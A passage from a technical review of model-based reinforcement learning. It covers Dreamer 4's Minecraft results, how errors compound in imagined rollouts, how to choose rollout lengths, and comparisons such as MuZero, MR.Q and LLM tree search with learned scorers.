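The person also found weaknesses, and Hafner and colleagues call the model "far from a full clone of the game". Its context covers only 9.6 seconds, although this is six times as long as in Oasis, and anything out of view for longer may look different when it reappears. Inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time, which is a serious problem in a task that depends on having three iron ingots and two sticks.

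Most of the model's knowledge can come from video without recorded actions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only part of it. They scored predictions on a scale from 0% (a model trained without actions) to 100% (a model trained with all of them). With 100 hours of actions, the model reached 85% on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another. With 10 hours, it reached 53% and 75%. When they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary world, the model reached 76% and 80% on the same measures in two other worlds that look very different.

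This is encouraging for settings where video is plentiful but records of actions are scarce. However, these predictions also covered only 16 frames, and the agent that found diamonds used all the action labels. The experiment doesn't show that a policy could learn the diamond task in a model trained with 100 hours of action labels.

### The penalty for leaving recorded behaviour

Dreamer 4 cannot collect new data where its world model is unreliable. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) studied the errors of a smaller Dreamer 4 world model trained on a 427-hour dataset. The model's false predictions were concentrated in combinations of situation and action that the data rarely covered. A policy that tries these combinations in imagined rollouts may learn to pursue rewards that don't exist in the game.

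The penalty discourages this by comparing the policy with a frozen copy from the end of the cloning phase. If the copy would choose an action 10% of the time, a policy that always chooses it has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. If the copy would choose it once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8. The policy can therefore turn an occasional habit of the players into a regular one for a fairly small penalty, but needs much stronger evidence to do something they almost never did.

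However, the policy is unlikely to discover a strategy that is missing from the recordings. Other researchers have gone back to collecting new data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a method for robot policies that retrains the world model on the updated policy's rollouts. It does this because a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

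### What produced the diamonds

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new world with an empty inventory. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of them, or seven episodes. No earlier agent had done this from recordings alone. With seven successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%. The iron pickaxe, the last tool needed before the diamond, gives a better basis for comparing agents:

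| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloning from web videos | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cloning from scratch, no task prompts | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cloning on the world model, no task prompts | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Cloning from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Cloning on Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Cloning on the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
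| Dreamer 4 (the same, plus imagination training) | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Gemma 3 is a general vision-language model, which processes both images and text.

The last two rows isolate the effect of imagination training, which raised iron-pickaxe success from 17% to 29%. Both agents use the same world model and task prompts, and the transformer stayed frozen during imagination training, so its features can't explain the difference. The agents were tested in the real game, so the policy can't have achieved this gain merely by exploiting errors in the model. Successful runs also became faster, taking an average of 13.3 minutes to get an iron pickaxe, compared with 17.0 before.

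Imagination training did little for the early items, which the cloned policy already obtained reliably. It helped most with iron. Of the episodes that reached iron ore, the share that produced an ingot rose from about 44% to 59%.

The gain from representation is larger. With task prompts, cloning from scratch produced an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, compared with 16.9% for cloning on the world model's features. Learning to predict video evidently gave the network features useful for choosing actions. The comparison with Gemma 3 (11.2%) is harder to interpret. Gemma had far more general pretraining, but the two also differed in their Minecraft data. The world model trained on all 2,541 hours, while the Gemma policy trained only on clips in which players completed a task. Some of the world model's advantage may therefore come from training on more footage of the game.

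The comparison with VPT also needs qualifying. Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth as much video, but VPT received no task prompts. Without prompts, behavioral cloning on the world model still made a stone pickaxe much more often than VPT did, but it made an iron pickaxe in only one of 1,000 episodes, compared with 169 of 1,000 with prompts.

### How the agent bridged 24,000 actions

An experienced player takes about 24,000 actions to find a diamond. Dreamer 4's discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 24,000 steps away is discounted to about 5 × 10⁻³² of its value, which a critic could not distinguish from zero. The rule of thumb from the background section gives an effective planning horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play.

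Hafner and colleagues addressed this with a fixed list of 25 prompts. The list starts with ten logs and 20 planks, continues through a crafting table, three pickaxes and a furnace, and ends with "mine diamond", which stays active until the episode ends. In imagination, the policy receives a reward for completing the current task instead of having to wait for the diamond. If the prompts divided the 24,000 actions evenly, each would cover 960, and a reward that far away would retain about 6% of its value after discounting. That is small but usable, especially with a critic that passes value back between rollouts.

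The last prompt covers a much longer stretch. Successful episodes reached the diamond after 20.7 minutes on average, about seven minutes later than the average for the iron pickaxe. The two averages come from different sets of episodes, so the gap only roughly measures the length of this stage, but seven minutes is more than 8,000 actions without a reward. This may be one reason why only about 2% of the episodes with an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond. The recordings also contain little footage of this stage. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports only 9.5 hours for the diamond stage in the part of the dataset it used, compared with 126 hours for collecting logs.

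Hafner and colleagues describe the result as learning successful long-horizon strategies. Much of the strategy is in the prompt list, though. Dreamer 4 did not have to discover that a furnace comes before an iron ingot, or decide when it had enough wood. DreamerV3 did more of this itself. It also received rewards for intermediate items, but nobody told it which item to pursue next. (Its 0.4% diamond rate isn't comparable with Dreamer 4's 0.7%, because its version of the game was easier and its episodes were half as long.)

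The results from the agents without prompts don't show how much of the planning Dreamer 4 could have done alone, because those agents lacked a goal as well as the list, and many of the players they copied were not looking for diamonds. A better test would give the agent the single prompt "mine diamond" for the whole hour.

Dreamer 4 does demonstrate reliability over a long chain of shorter tasks. The iron pickaxe is the 23rd prompt, so a success rate of 29% corresponds to about 95% per prompt, compared with about 93% for the cloned policy. Small improvements in each skill therefore compound into a large difference at the end, and each skill has to work from whatever situation the previous one left behind. This is a form of long-horizon control, but it depends on someone being able to write the list of prompts. For Minecraft, the crafting recipes supply most of that list. Hafner and colleagues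 leave discovering such goals automatically to future work.

### Replications and successors

The code for Dreamer 4 is not public, and Ryu and colleagues note that the rule for moving from one prompt to the next is also unpublished. Several groups have rebuilt parts of the system. According to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026), a company blog post, a team backed by the firm Reactor released a reproduction of the Minecraft world model in July 2026, without behaviour cloning or imagination training. The team found it more stable to predict clean data. *Dreamer-MC*, another open Minecraft version, contains only the code for running the world model.

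Kang-il Lee tried a smaller version on four GPUs with a context of 64 frames. Lee reports in *Building World Model from Scratch* that the Minecraft frames became very blurry after a few steps, though training had not finished. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* covers all three phases, but its published agent performs only a simple simulated task, catching a ball in a cup. None of these projects reproduces the diamond result.

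Ryu and colleagues at MIT have since outperformed Dreamer 4 with a different method. In their system, Mirror, a video model generates the next second or two of play as a skilled player might perform it, and a second network infers the mouse and keyboard actions that would produce those frames. Mirror then acts in the game, observes the result and generates a new plan. It uses no imagination training or rewards. When trained only on recordings, it obtained diamonds in seven of 128 episodes (5.5%), compared with seven of 1,000 for Dreamer 4.

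The difference is too large to be luck, but we can't tell from it which method is better. Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters and was trained on other video before it learned Minecraft. Mirror also uses a hand-written list of 16 subgoals and a program that picks the next one based on the inventory. Without subgoals, it could complete some tasks lasting three to five minutes, but not the hour-long diamond task. Ryu and colleagues expect vision-language models to take over the high-level planning.

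Language models can already do much of that planning. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), a group of language-model agents finished the whole game by writing programs to control their players.

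## Choosing how far to imagine

DreamerV3 imagines only 15 steps at a time, even in tasks that last thousands. Longer rollouts would cover more of the task, but the world model's predictions get worse with every step. The best length depends on how fast those errors grow and how accurately the critic estimates the rewards that come after the rollout ends.

### How errors compound

In a branched rollout, only the first prediction starts from a recorded state, and each later one builds on the errors before it. Lai, Shen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* that after a few steps the imagined states leave the region where the model is accurate, so each new prediction also adds a larger error.

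The speed of this growth depends on the environment. Suppose the model adds an error of at most ε at each step, and the environment multiplies any existing difference between two states by L. After k steps, the total error can reach

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

A pendulum coming to rest has an L below 1, because it ends up in the same place wherever it starts. With ε = 0.01 and L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1. A robot about to lose its balance has an L above 1. With the same ε and L = 1.1, the error can reach 0.32 after 15 steps and 44 after 64.

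In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) recorded 450 steps of a simulated one-legged robot hopping, then replayed the same actions 1,000 times in a learned model. The predictions spread further and further apart, and the regular hopping motion faded.

Short rollouts limit this error but rely more on the critic. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off using the usual estimate of a state's value, which is the sum of n imagined rewards plus the critic's estimate for the last state multiplied by γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, that multiplier is 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.37 after 100. Short rollouts also stay close to the recorded states, many of which come from older and worse policies, so the agent gets little practice in the situations its current policy would lead to.

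### A bound on branched rollouts

Janner and colleagues turned part of this trade-off into a formula. They compared a policy's real return, η[π], with its return under a scheme of branched rollouts of length k, and derived a limit on how much worse the real return can be:

η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2r_max [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1−γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1−γ) + kε_m/(1−γ)]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward. The policy shift, ε_π, measures how much the current policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that collected the data. The model error, ε_m, measures how much the model's predicted distribution over next states differs from the real one in states that the current policy visits. Both use the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

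The two policy-shift terms add up to γᵏε_π/(1−γ)², because γ + (1−γ) = 1. Apart from the constant factor 2r_max, the penalty is therefore

γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m/(1−γ)

The policy-shift term shrinks as k grows, because longer rollouts take the agent further from the old policy's behaviour. The model-error term grows by the same amount with every step. Extending a rollout from k to k + 1 steps saves γᵏε_π/(1−γ) and costs ε_m/(1−γ), so an extra step pays as long as

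γᵏ > ε_m/ε_π

At γ = 0.99, this gives the following lengths:

| Model error as a fraction of policy shift | Best k | Reduction in the penalty compared with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 69 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 230 | 67% |

The best rollout length depends strongly on model quality, and it is zero if the model error is at least as large as the policy shift. When the best length is short, the choice matters little. For example, when the ratio of model error to policy shift is 0.9, the best length is 11 steps, which lowers the penalty by less than 1%. The best length also depends on the discount factor, and at DreamerV3's γ = 0.997 it is 36 steps for the same ratio.

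However, the formula is a poor guide to the size of the loss. With a policy shift of 0.1 and a model error of 0.05, the penalty at the best length is about 1,700 times the largest reward. The return can't exceed 100 times the largest reward at γ = 0.99, so the bound guarantees nothing. The formula also has no term for the critic's errors, which matter a lot when rollouts are short.

Fan and Ramadge (2020) also point out, in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, that the bound is for environments with random transitions, but Janner and colleagues tested their method in deterministic simulators. In such a simulator, a model that misses the next state by even a millimetre has a total variation distance of 1 from the true transition. Following the bound literally would then mean using no imagined rollouts.

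Fan and Ramadge, whose own analysis always favours short branches, also object that the bound favours long rollouts when the model is almost perfect, even though errors always accumulate. This objection seems weaker, because an almost perfect model accumulates little error, and long rollouts let the agent practise in states that its new policy will reach.

### Why the pessimistic version rejects the model

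In practice, researchers usually know the model's error only on data from the old policy. Janner and colleagues also derived a bound that uses this error and assumes the worst about the effect of changing the policy. It replaces ε_m with ε_m + 2ε_π in the penalty for each step. An extra step then adds a penalty of at least 2ε_π/(1−γ) but reduces the other penalties by at most ε_π/(1−γ), so the best rollout length under this bound is always zero, even for a model that makes no errors on the recorded data.

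To test whether this pessimism is justified, they trained a model on one policy's data and kept improving the policy without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data. They then estimated the current error as ε_m plus a measured slope times ε_π. The pessimistic bound in effect uses a slope of 2. Under the more realistic bound, imagined rollouts help only if the slope is below 1, with enough margin to cover the error on the old data as well.

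MBPO makes many short branched rollouts and trains soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free method, on them. On a simulated four-legged robot task, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC alone did after 3 million. Training SAC more often on the same real data, without a model, gave only a small part of this improvement.

The results for different rollout lengths support the short-rollout rule. On the hopping task, the best schedule raised the length from 1 to 15 steps during training, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for usable 200-step rollouts, but training on them worked less well than training on shorter ones. At 500 steps, the rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues used only single-step rollouts on three of the six tasks.

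One-step rollouts work because the critic passes value from state to state, as it did in Sutton's maze. They also gave the policy little chance to exploit the model's errors. On the hopping task, returns in the model closely tracked real returns, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns.

### Planning less far ahead

An agent can also shorten its planning horizon by lowering its discount factor. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) shows that this can produce a better policy even when the real task has a long horizon and computation is unlimited.

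They treat planning as a form of overfitting. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the best policy is the same whatever the model predicts about the future. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some model, and near 1 almost any policy could be. A planner with a high γ therefore has more policies to choose from, and with little data it is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

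Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. The first comes from ignoring distant rewards and disappears as γ approaches the task's true discount factor. The second comes from errors in the estimated model, which grows with γ and falls as one over the square root of the number of samples. The best γ is usually an intermediate value that rises as data accumulates.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions each. The true discount factor was 0.99, and the agent estimated its model from 5 to 50 short recordings. Planning with a lower discount factor often improved real performance, and the best discount factor increased with the number of recordings.

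Lowering the discount factor is a different adjustment from shortening the rollout. Dreamer's rollouts are short, but its critic estimates returns hundreds of steps ahead. Because the critic learns mostly from imagined rollouts, errors in the world model can still affect those estimates. An agent with very little data may therefore need a lower discount factor as well as short rollouts.

### Controlling the errors

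MBPO, like Dreamer, starts its imagined rollouts from recorded states. Lai and colleagues added a second model that runs backwards, predicting which state came before. From one recorded state, their agent imagines a few steps into the past and a few into the future. This produces a longer sequence, with errors compounding separately in each direction. Their method learned faster than MBPO and reached better final performance.

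MBPO trains an ensemble of seven networks on different random samples of the data and picks one at random for each imagined step. A policy that exploits an error in one network will usually fail in the others. The networks' predictions also tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce, so the size of the difference is a rough measure of how far to trust a prediction.

A fixed rollout length is too long in unfamiliar states and too short in familiar ones. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much error accumulates from each state and sets its planning horizon accordingly. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) presents MACURA, which ends a rollout when the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. MACURA bases this threshold on the uncertainty after the first imagined step, so users have only one main setting to tune.

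Small errors can add up even when each prediction looks safe. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) therefore also track accumulated uncertainty. Their method, Infoprop, separates randomness in the environment from uncertainty due to a lack of data, and reduces the latter's effect on the imagined states. It stops a rollout if one prediction is more uncertain than 99% of those on recorded data, or if the accumulated uncertainty exceeds a limit. On the hopping task, it produced consistent rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO and a cap of 10 for MACURA.

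But better rollouts did not always improve learning. Infoprop matched or beat MACURA on several tasks but was unstable on a simulated humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the likely cause is a critic that overfits and then loses its ability to learn.

**Training the model on its own outputs.** A model that trains only on recorded states never learns to cope with its own mistakes. Researchers can instead feed its predictions back in during training and score the whole sequence. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared ways of choosing the length of these training sequences for a model of a four-legged robot:

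| Length of training sequences | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Total rollout steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Until ensemble disagreement rises, at most 32 | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The model trained on 8-step sequences was the most accurate over 32 steps but the least accurate over 160. A short test can therefore favour the wrong model for long rollouts. The adaptive version began with short sequences and lengthened them as the networks' predictions came to agree. It was the most accurate over 160 steps and needed 72% less rollout computation than the 32-step version. Zymla and colleagues measured prediction error here, so the table doesn't show how well a policy would learn in each model.

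### When long rollouts pay

The case for short rollouts comes mainly from agents that keep collecting real experience. If such an agent's critic overestimates a state, the agent will visit that state, find less reward than expected, and correct the estimate. An agent that learns only from recordings can't make this correction. The usual remedy is to combine short rollouts with a penalty for unfamiliar actions, much as Dreamer 4 penalises departures from recorded behaviour.

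In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty and made the rollouts much longer. Their agent, Neubay, uses one network from an ensemble of 100 for each whole rollout. A rollout ends only when the episode ends or the disagreement between the networks exceeds a set threshold. On most tasks, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

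Ni and colleagues then lowered the threshold so that rollouts stopped earlier. These are the average scores on 12 sets of recordings from simulated walking and running robots, where 100 is roughly expert level:

| Maximum disagreement before the rollout stops | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest value in the recorded data | 80.1 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 |

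Performance collapsed when rollouts stopped earlier, even though the imagined data should have been more accurate. This happened because the critic's estimates rose far above the returns that the policy actually achieved. Long rollouts reduce this problem by replacing the critic's estimate with imagined rewards. At γ = 0.99, for example, the critic's estimate after 512 steps has a weight of only 0.6%.

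This result conflicts less with Janner and colleagues' findings than it first appears to. Their 200-step rollouts ran to full length even through states that the model had learned poorly, whereas Neubay continues a rollout only while its networks' predictions agree. Neubay also normalises the values inside its networks to keep predicted states from growing without limit. In one test without normalisation, the predicted states began to diverge after about ten steps.

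Neubay's results don't show that long rollouts are generally better, either. The best penalty-based method averaged 83.6 on the same 12 datasets. Neubay did well when the recordings covered many situations or came from poor policies, but was weaker when they covered a narrow range. On mazes with a four-legged robot, it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best other model-based method. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. Such tuning is common in these comparisons, but an agent with only recordings could not do it.

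Park and colleagues lengthened rollouts differently, with a model called MAC that takes a sequence of ten actions and predicts the state after the last one. A 100-step rollout then needs only ten predictions, which gives errors fewer chances to compound. To avoid giving the model unfamiliar inputs, the policy generates several action sequences that resemble the recorded ones and chooses the one with the highest estimated value.

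Park and colleagues tested MAC on simulated tasks whose hardest versions take 700 to 3,000 steps, with up to 100 million recorded steps for training. MAC solved a long button puzzle 99% of the time and a task with eight cubes 30% of the time, while the other model-based methods scored 1% or less on both. MAC could not solve the eight-cube task with single-step predictions. Sequences of 25 actions also did worse than sequences of ten, because the outcome of a longer sequence is harder to predict. On a giant maze with a humanoid robot, MAC scored 0%, while the best model-free method reached 82%. They attribute this failure to the abrupt changes in motion when the robot's feet hit the ground, which are hard to model.

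For an agent that can keep collecting data, these results favour starting with rollouts of 1 to 15 steps and extending them only if real performance improves. Long rollouts are more promising when the agent has only recordings to learn from, the recordings cover the task broadly, and the agent can detect when its model becomes unreliable. Ensemble disagreement is an imperfect detector, since networks trained on the same limited data can make the same wrong prediction.

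### A diagnosis of DreamerV3

In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (July 2026), Schäfer, Moller and colleagues examine what goes wrong in long rollouts. They argue that world models learn to continue a motion smoothly without representing the forces behind it, such as friction and ground contact. They tested this on DreamerV3 with a simulated two-legged walker.

Their measure is the average squared difference between each state in a rollout and a simple extrapolation from the state before, which assumes that the body keeps moving up or down at the same speed. It doesn't measure accuracy, because this speed also changes in real walking whenever a foot lands. At a rollout length of 16, the imagined motion scored about 180 times as high as real motion under the same policy, and at 64, about 30 times as high.

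These ratios are less informative than they look. Most of the imagined deviation came in the first one or two steps, as the model switched from observing to imagining, and a smooth stretch followed. A longer rollout dilutes this jump, so the ratio falls. The ratios therefore don't show errors compounding with length. The smooth stretch is more informative, because it lacks the sharp spikes that real walking shows at each footfall.

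The main test varied the friction of the floor from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. On slippery floors the real walker began to fail, and its reward dropped from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth. Over 64 steps, the measure for real motion rose as friction fell, but the measure for imagined motion stayed flat. Over 16 steps, neither measure changed, because slipping takes several footfalls to show, so a check on short rollouts would have missed this difference.

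Because the first model had been trained only on normal floors, Schäfer and colleagues trained another on the full range of friction. Its imagined motion didn't respond to friction either. However, each rollout began from only five observed time steps, an eighth of a second, which is less than one stride, so the model may have had too little evidence that the floor was slippery. In this version of the test, the difference between the real and imagined responses was also too small to be statistically clear.

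Schäfer and colleagues also trained a policy on imagined rollouts of 64 steps instead of 15. Its reward settled at about 400, compared with about 955 for the standard agent, and training was unstable throughout. They don't claim that the missing forces caused the drop. Dreamer's λ-return is another possible explanation. With λ = 0.95, the critic's estimate at the end of a 64-step rollout has a weight of only about 4%, so the extra steps add little foresight, but they do add many more training states from late in the rollout, where the model is least reliable.

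The evidence comes from one task and one family of world models, and the main measure tracks only the body's vertical motion. The friction result held for three separately trained models, but the ratios of 180 and 30 and the 64-step policy each come from a single training run.

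## Telling whether looking ahead pays

A world model takes computation to train and introduces errors, so an agent may do better without one. The basic test is to compare an agent that uses a model with the same agent without it, giving both the same real experience and the same computation. Computation matters because an agent with a model usually makes many more updates per real step. Unless the other agent makes as many, any advantage may come from the extra training rather than the model.

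### Imagined experience against replay

An agent can get extra training without a world model by replaying its recorded steps. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argue in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that replay works like a perfect model that covers only what happened. An agent that uses an imperfect model to imagine steps from recorded states should therefore learn no better than one that replays the real steps.

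They tested this against SimPLe, the agent that learned Atari games by predicting pixels. SimPLe's developers had compared it with Rainbow after about 100,000 real steps, or two hours of play, but with Rainbow settings suited to runs of 50 million steps. Van Hasselt and colleagues made Rainbow train after every step instead of every fourth, and changed two other settings. The tuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score on 26 games after 70,000 steps and was about 25% better after 100,000. It also needed less computation, training on 3.2 million replayed steps compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones.

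The same kind of test gave the opposite result on simulated robots, where Janner and colleagues found that training more often on real data accounted for only a small part of MBPO's improvement. A likely reason is that a model, unlike replay, can predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in a recorded state.

Van Hasselt and colleagues expect models to be more useful for looking ahead when choosing an action than for generating training experience. If a model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, training on imagined trips through it puts the error into the critic. An agent that uses the model only to choose actions would walk to the supposed shortcut, find a wall and correct the model. In a small grid of four rooms, the agent needed fewer steps when it looked further ahead.

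They also tried imagining backwards from recorded states. When a backward prediction is wrong, the agent updates the value of a state that may not exist, which does less harm than giving a real state a wrong value. In the four rooms, the agent that imagined backwards learned faster than one that imagined forwards.

### MuZero: a useful model that isn't realistic

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One network turns recent observations into a latent state. A second predicts the reward and the next latent state from a latent state and an action. A third predicts the policy and the value from each latent state. During training, MuZero runs the model for five steps along recorded actions and corrects only its errors in reward, value and policy. The model isn't trained to reproduce the board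 or the screen, and its latent state doesn't have to match the real state of the game.

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one state at a time:

1. Starting from the current state, follow actions that have scored well so far, or that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching an action the search hasn't tried, use the model to predict its reward, the next state and that state's value.
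3. Add the result to the average score of every action on the path, and start again.

MuZero runs 800 rounds of search in board games, or 50 in Atari, then chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one. The policy network learns to reproduce these choices. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), search improves the training targets, and training on them improves later searches.

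MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go, even though AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of each game and MuZero wasn't given the rules. A model can therefore be useful without being realistic, as long as it predicts what the decision depends on. Dreamer learned almost nothing without its image signal, but MuZero's model learns from values and search results as well as rewards, which probably helps when rewards are rare.

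Schrittwieser and colleagues also compared MuZero with a model-free version on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, keeping the network size and the amount of training the same. The model-free version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. More search at test time helped less in Atari than in Go, where MuZero kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search per move, a hundred times as much as in training. Across the Atari games, scores levelled off at about 100 rounds of search, and the policy network did well even without search.

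### Planning to learn and planning to act

MuZero uses search for three purposes: to produce training targets, to choose actions while collecting data, and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated them in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Go on a small board and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In this table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full MuZero:

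| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (training targets look one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Collecting data only | 66.7% |
| Training targets and collecting data | 90.3% |
| All three | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Once the policy had learned from the search results, searching again at test time added little, except in Go and in a task that involves swinging up a two-link pendulum.

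Limiting the search tree to a depth of two steps made little difference in most tasks and still gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go. More rounds of search during training helped up to a point, but too many reduced performance in many tasks. In the test, using 625 rounds instead of the usual 10 to 50 lowered the median score by 4.7 points.

An inaccurate model explains only part of this. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator in the test, and the median gain was only about two points. (Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the simulator also gave away hidden information, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.)

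They then replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action, including those the policy considers bad. Performance collapsed even with the real simulator, and in Sokoban the agent did much worse than if it had just followed its policy. This is probably because the value network had learned from states that the policy visits and was less reliable elsewhere, so the broader search found states that the network overrated. Lookahead can therefore fail even when the agent correctly predicts what each action leads to.

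Search also did little to help agents in unfamiliar places. In a simplified Pacman game with new mazes, searching with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 rounds and then hurt. Searching with the real simulator helped more, but scores stayed well below those of an agent trained on such mazes. Most of these environments were deterministic and fully visible, so the results may not hold where much of the state is hidden.

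### Features or rollouts

A network that learns to predict the future also learns features, internal descriptions of the situation that can make values and good actions easier to learn. A world model might help mainly through these features, with the rollouts adding little. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

The MR.Q agent trains an encoder to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode ends, up to five steps ahead along recorded actions. The critic and policy use the encoder's features but learn only from real experience, not imagined rollouts, and the agent never looks ahead when choosing actions.

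They compared it with DreamerV3 and with TD-MPC2, a model-based agent that does look ahead when acting:

| Benchmark | MR.Q | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots, 5 tasks (1 = the model-free agent TD3) | 1.46 | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| Robot control from joint readings, 28 tasks (maximum 1,000) | 835 | 530 | 783 |
| Robot control from images, 28 tasks (maximum 1,000) | 602 | 463 | 492 |

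DreamerV3 did better than MR.Q on Atari, with 40 times as many parameters. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the predictive training from MR.Q, its average score fell on all four benchmarks, including by 190 points on the tasks with joint readings and by 70 on those with images. Learning to predict therefore helped MR.Q even though it never used the predictions to plan.

A mathematical result supports the same conclusion. Suppose an agent estimates value as a weighted sum of fixed features. It can learn the weights by temporal-difference learning on recorded steps, or fit a linear model to the same steps and add up the rewards the model predicts. Fujimoto and colleagues prove, following earlier work, that both methods give the same weights. In this setting, the rollouts add nothing, and only better features can improve the estimate. The proof doesn't cover the non-linear networks that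 real agents, including MR.Q, use.

MR.Q and DreamerV3 differ in much more than their use of rollouts, so their benchmark results don't settle whether rollouts help. Experiments that vary only the imagined training show a benefit. Imagination training raised Dreamer 4's success rate while its transformer stayed frozen. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer imagined rollouts produced better robot policies within the range tested, possibly because more of them reached a success the policy could learn from.

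MR.Q also isn't designed for tasks where rewards are hard to find. It scored 50 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 1,310 for DreamerV3. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that researchers may need more complex tasks than the standard benchmarks to see a reliable benefit from planning.

Learning to predict doesn't guarantee good features. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that learned only to predict for a million random steps, then froze their features and learned values. They did worse than an agent that trained its features on prediction and value together, though the random data may partly explain the gap.

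A developer who wants to know whether a gain comes from predictive training or from rollouts needs to compare three versions of the agent: one with neither, one with only predictive training, and one with both. If the second does as well as the third, the developer can keep the predictive training, drop the rollouts, and save the computation they require.

### How accurate the scorer must be

Agents built on language models often have no trained critic, so another language model may score the imagined outcomes. Suppose an agent considers two actions, and exactly one leads to success. A world model predicts both outcomes correctly, and a scorer judges each a success or a failure. If the verdicts differ, the agent takes the action whose outcome was judged a success. If they are the same, it picks at random.

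If each verdict is right 90% of the time, both are right in 81% of cases. In another 18%, the verdicts match and the agent guesses. Half of those guesses are right, so the agent chooses correctly 81% + 9% = 90% of the time. With a scorer that is right 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 60%.

Whether this helps depends on how good the agent's first choice is. If the policy alone picks the better action 70% of the time, the 90% scorer improves its choices and the 60% scorer makes them worse. The difference grows over a long task. The chance of getting ten such choices right in a row is 2.8% for the policy alone, 35% with the 90% scorer and 0.6% with the 60% scorer.

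Errors in the world model reduce this advantage. If the model swaps the two outcomes in one case out of five, the agent with the 90% scorer chooses correctly only 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

Scoring also gets harder as the agent considers more actions. If only one of ten candidates is good, the 90% scorer will wrongly approve about one of the nine bad ones. The agent then picks the good action 59% of the time with the 90% scorer and 15% of the time with the 60% scorer.

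Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* One language model wrote database queries or short programs for maths problems, and another scored them. In re-ranking, the simplest method, the first model wrote several complete answers and the agent submitted the highest-scoring one. In tree search, the first model built answers piece by piece, extending the highest-scoring partial answer.

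They first simulated scorers of different accuracy by randomly reversing some correct scores. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the scorer was right 80% of the time or less, and did better only at about 90%. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

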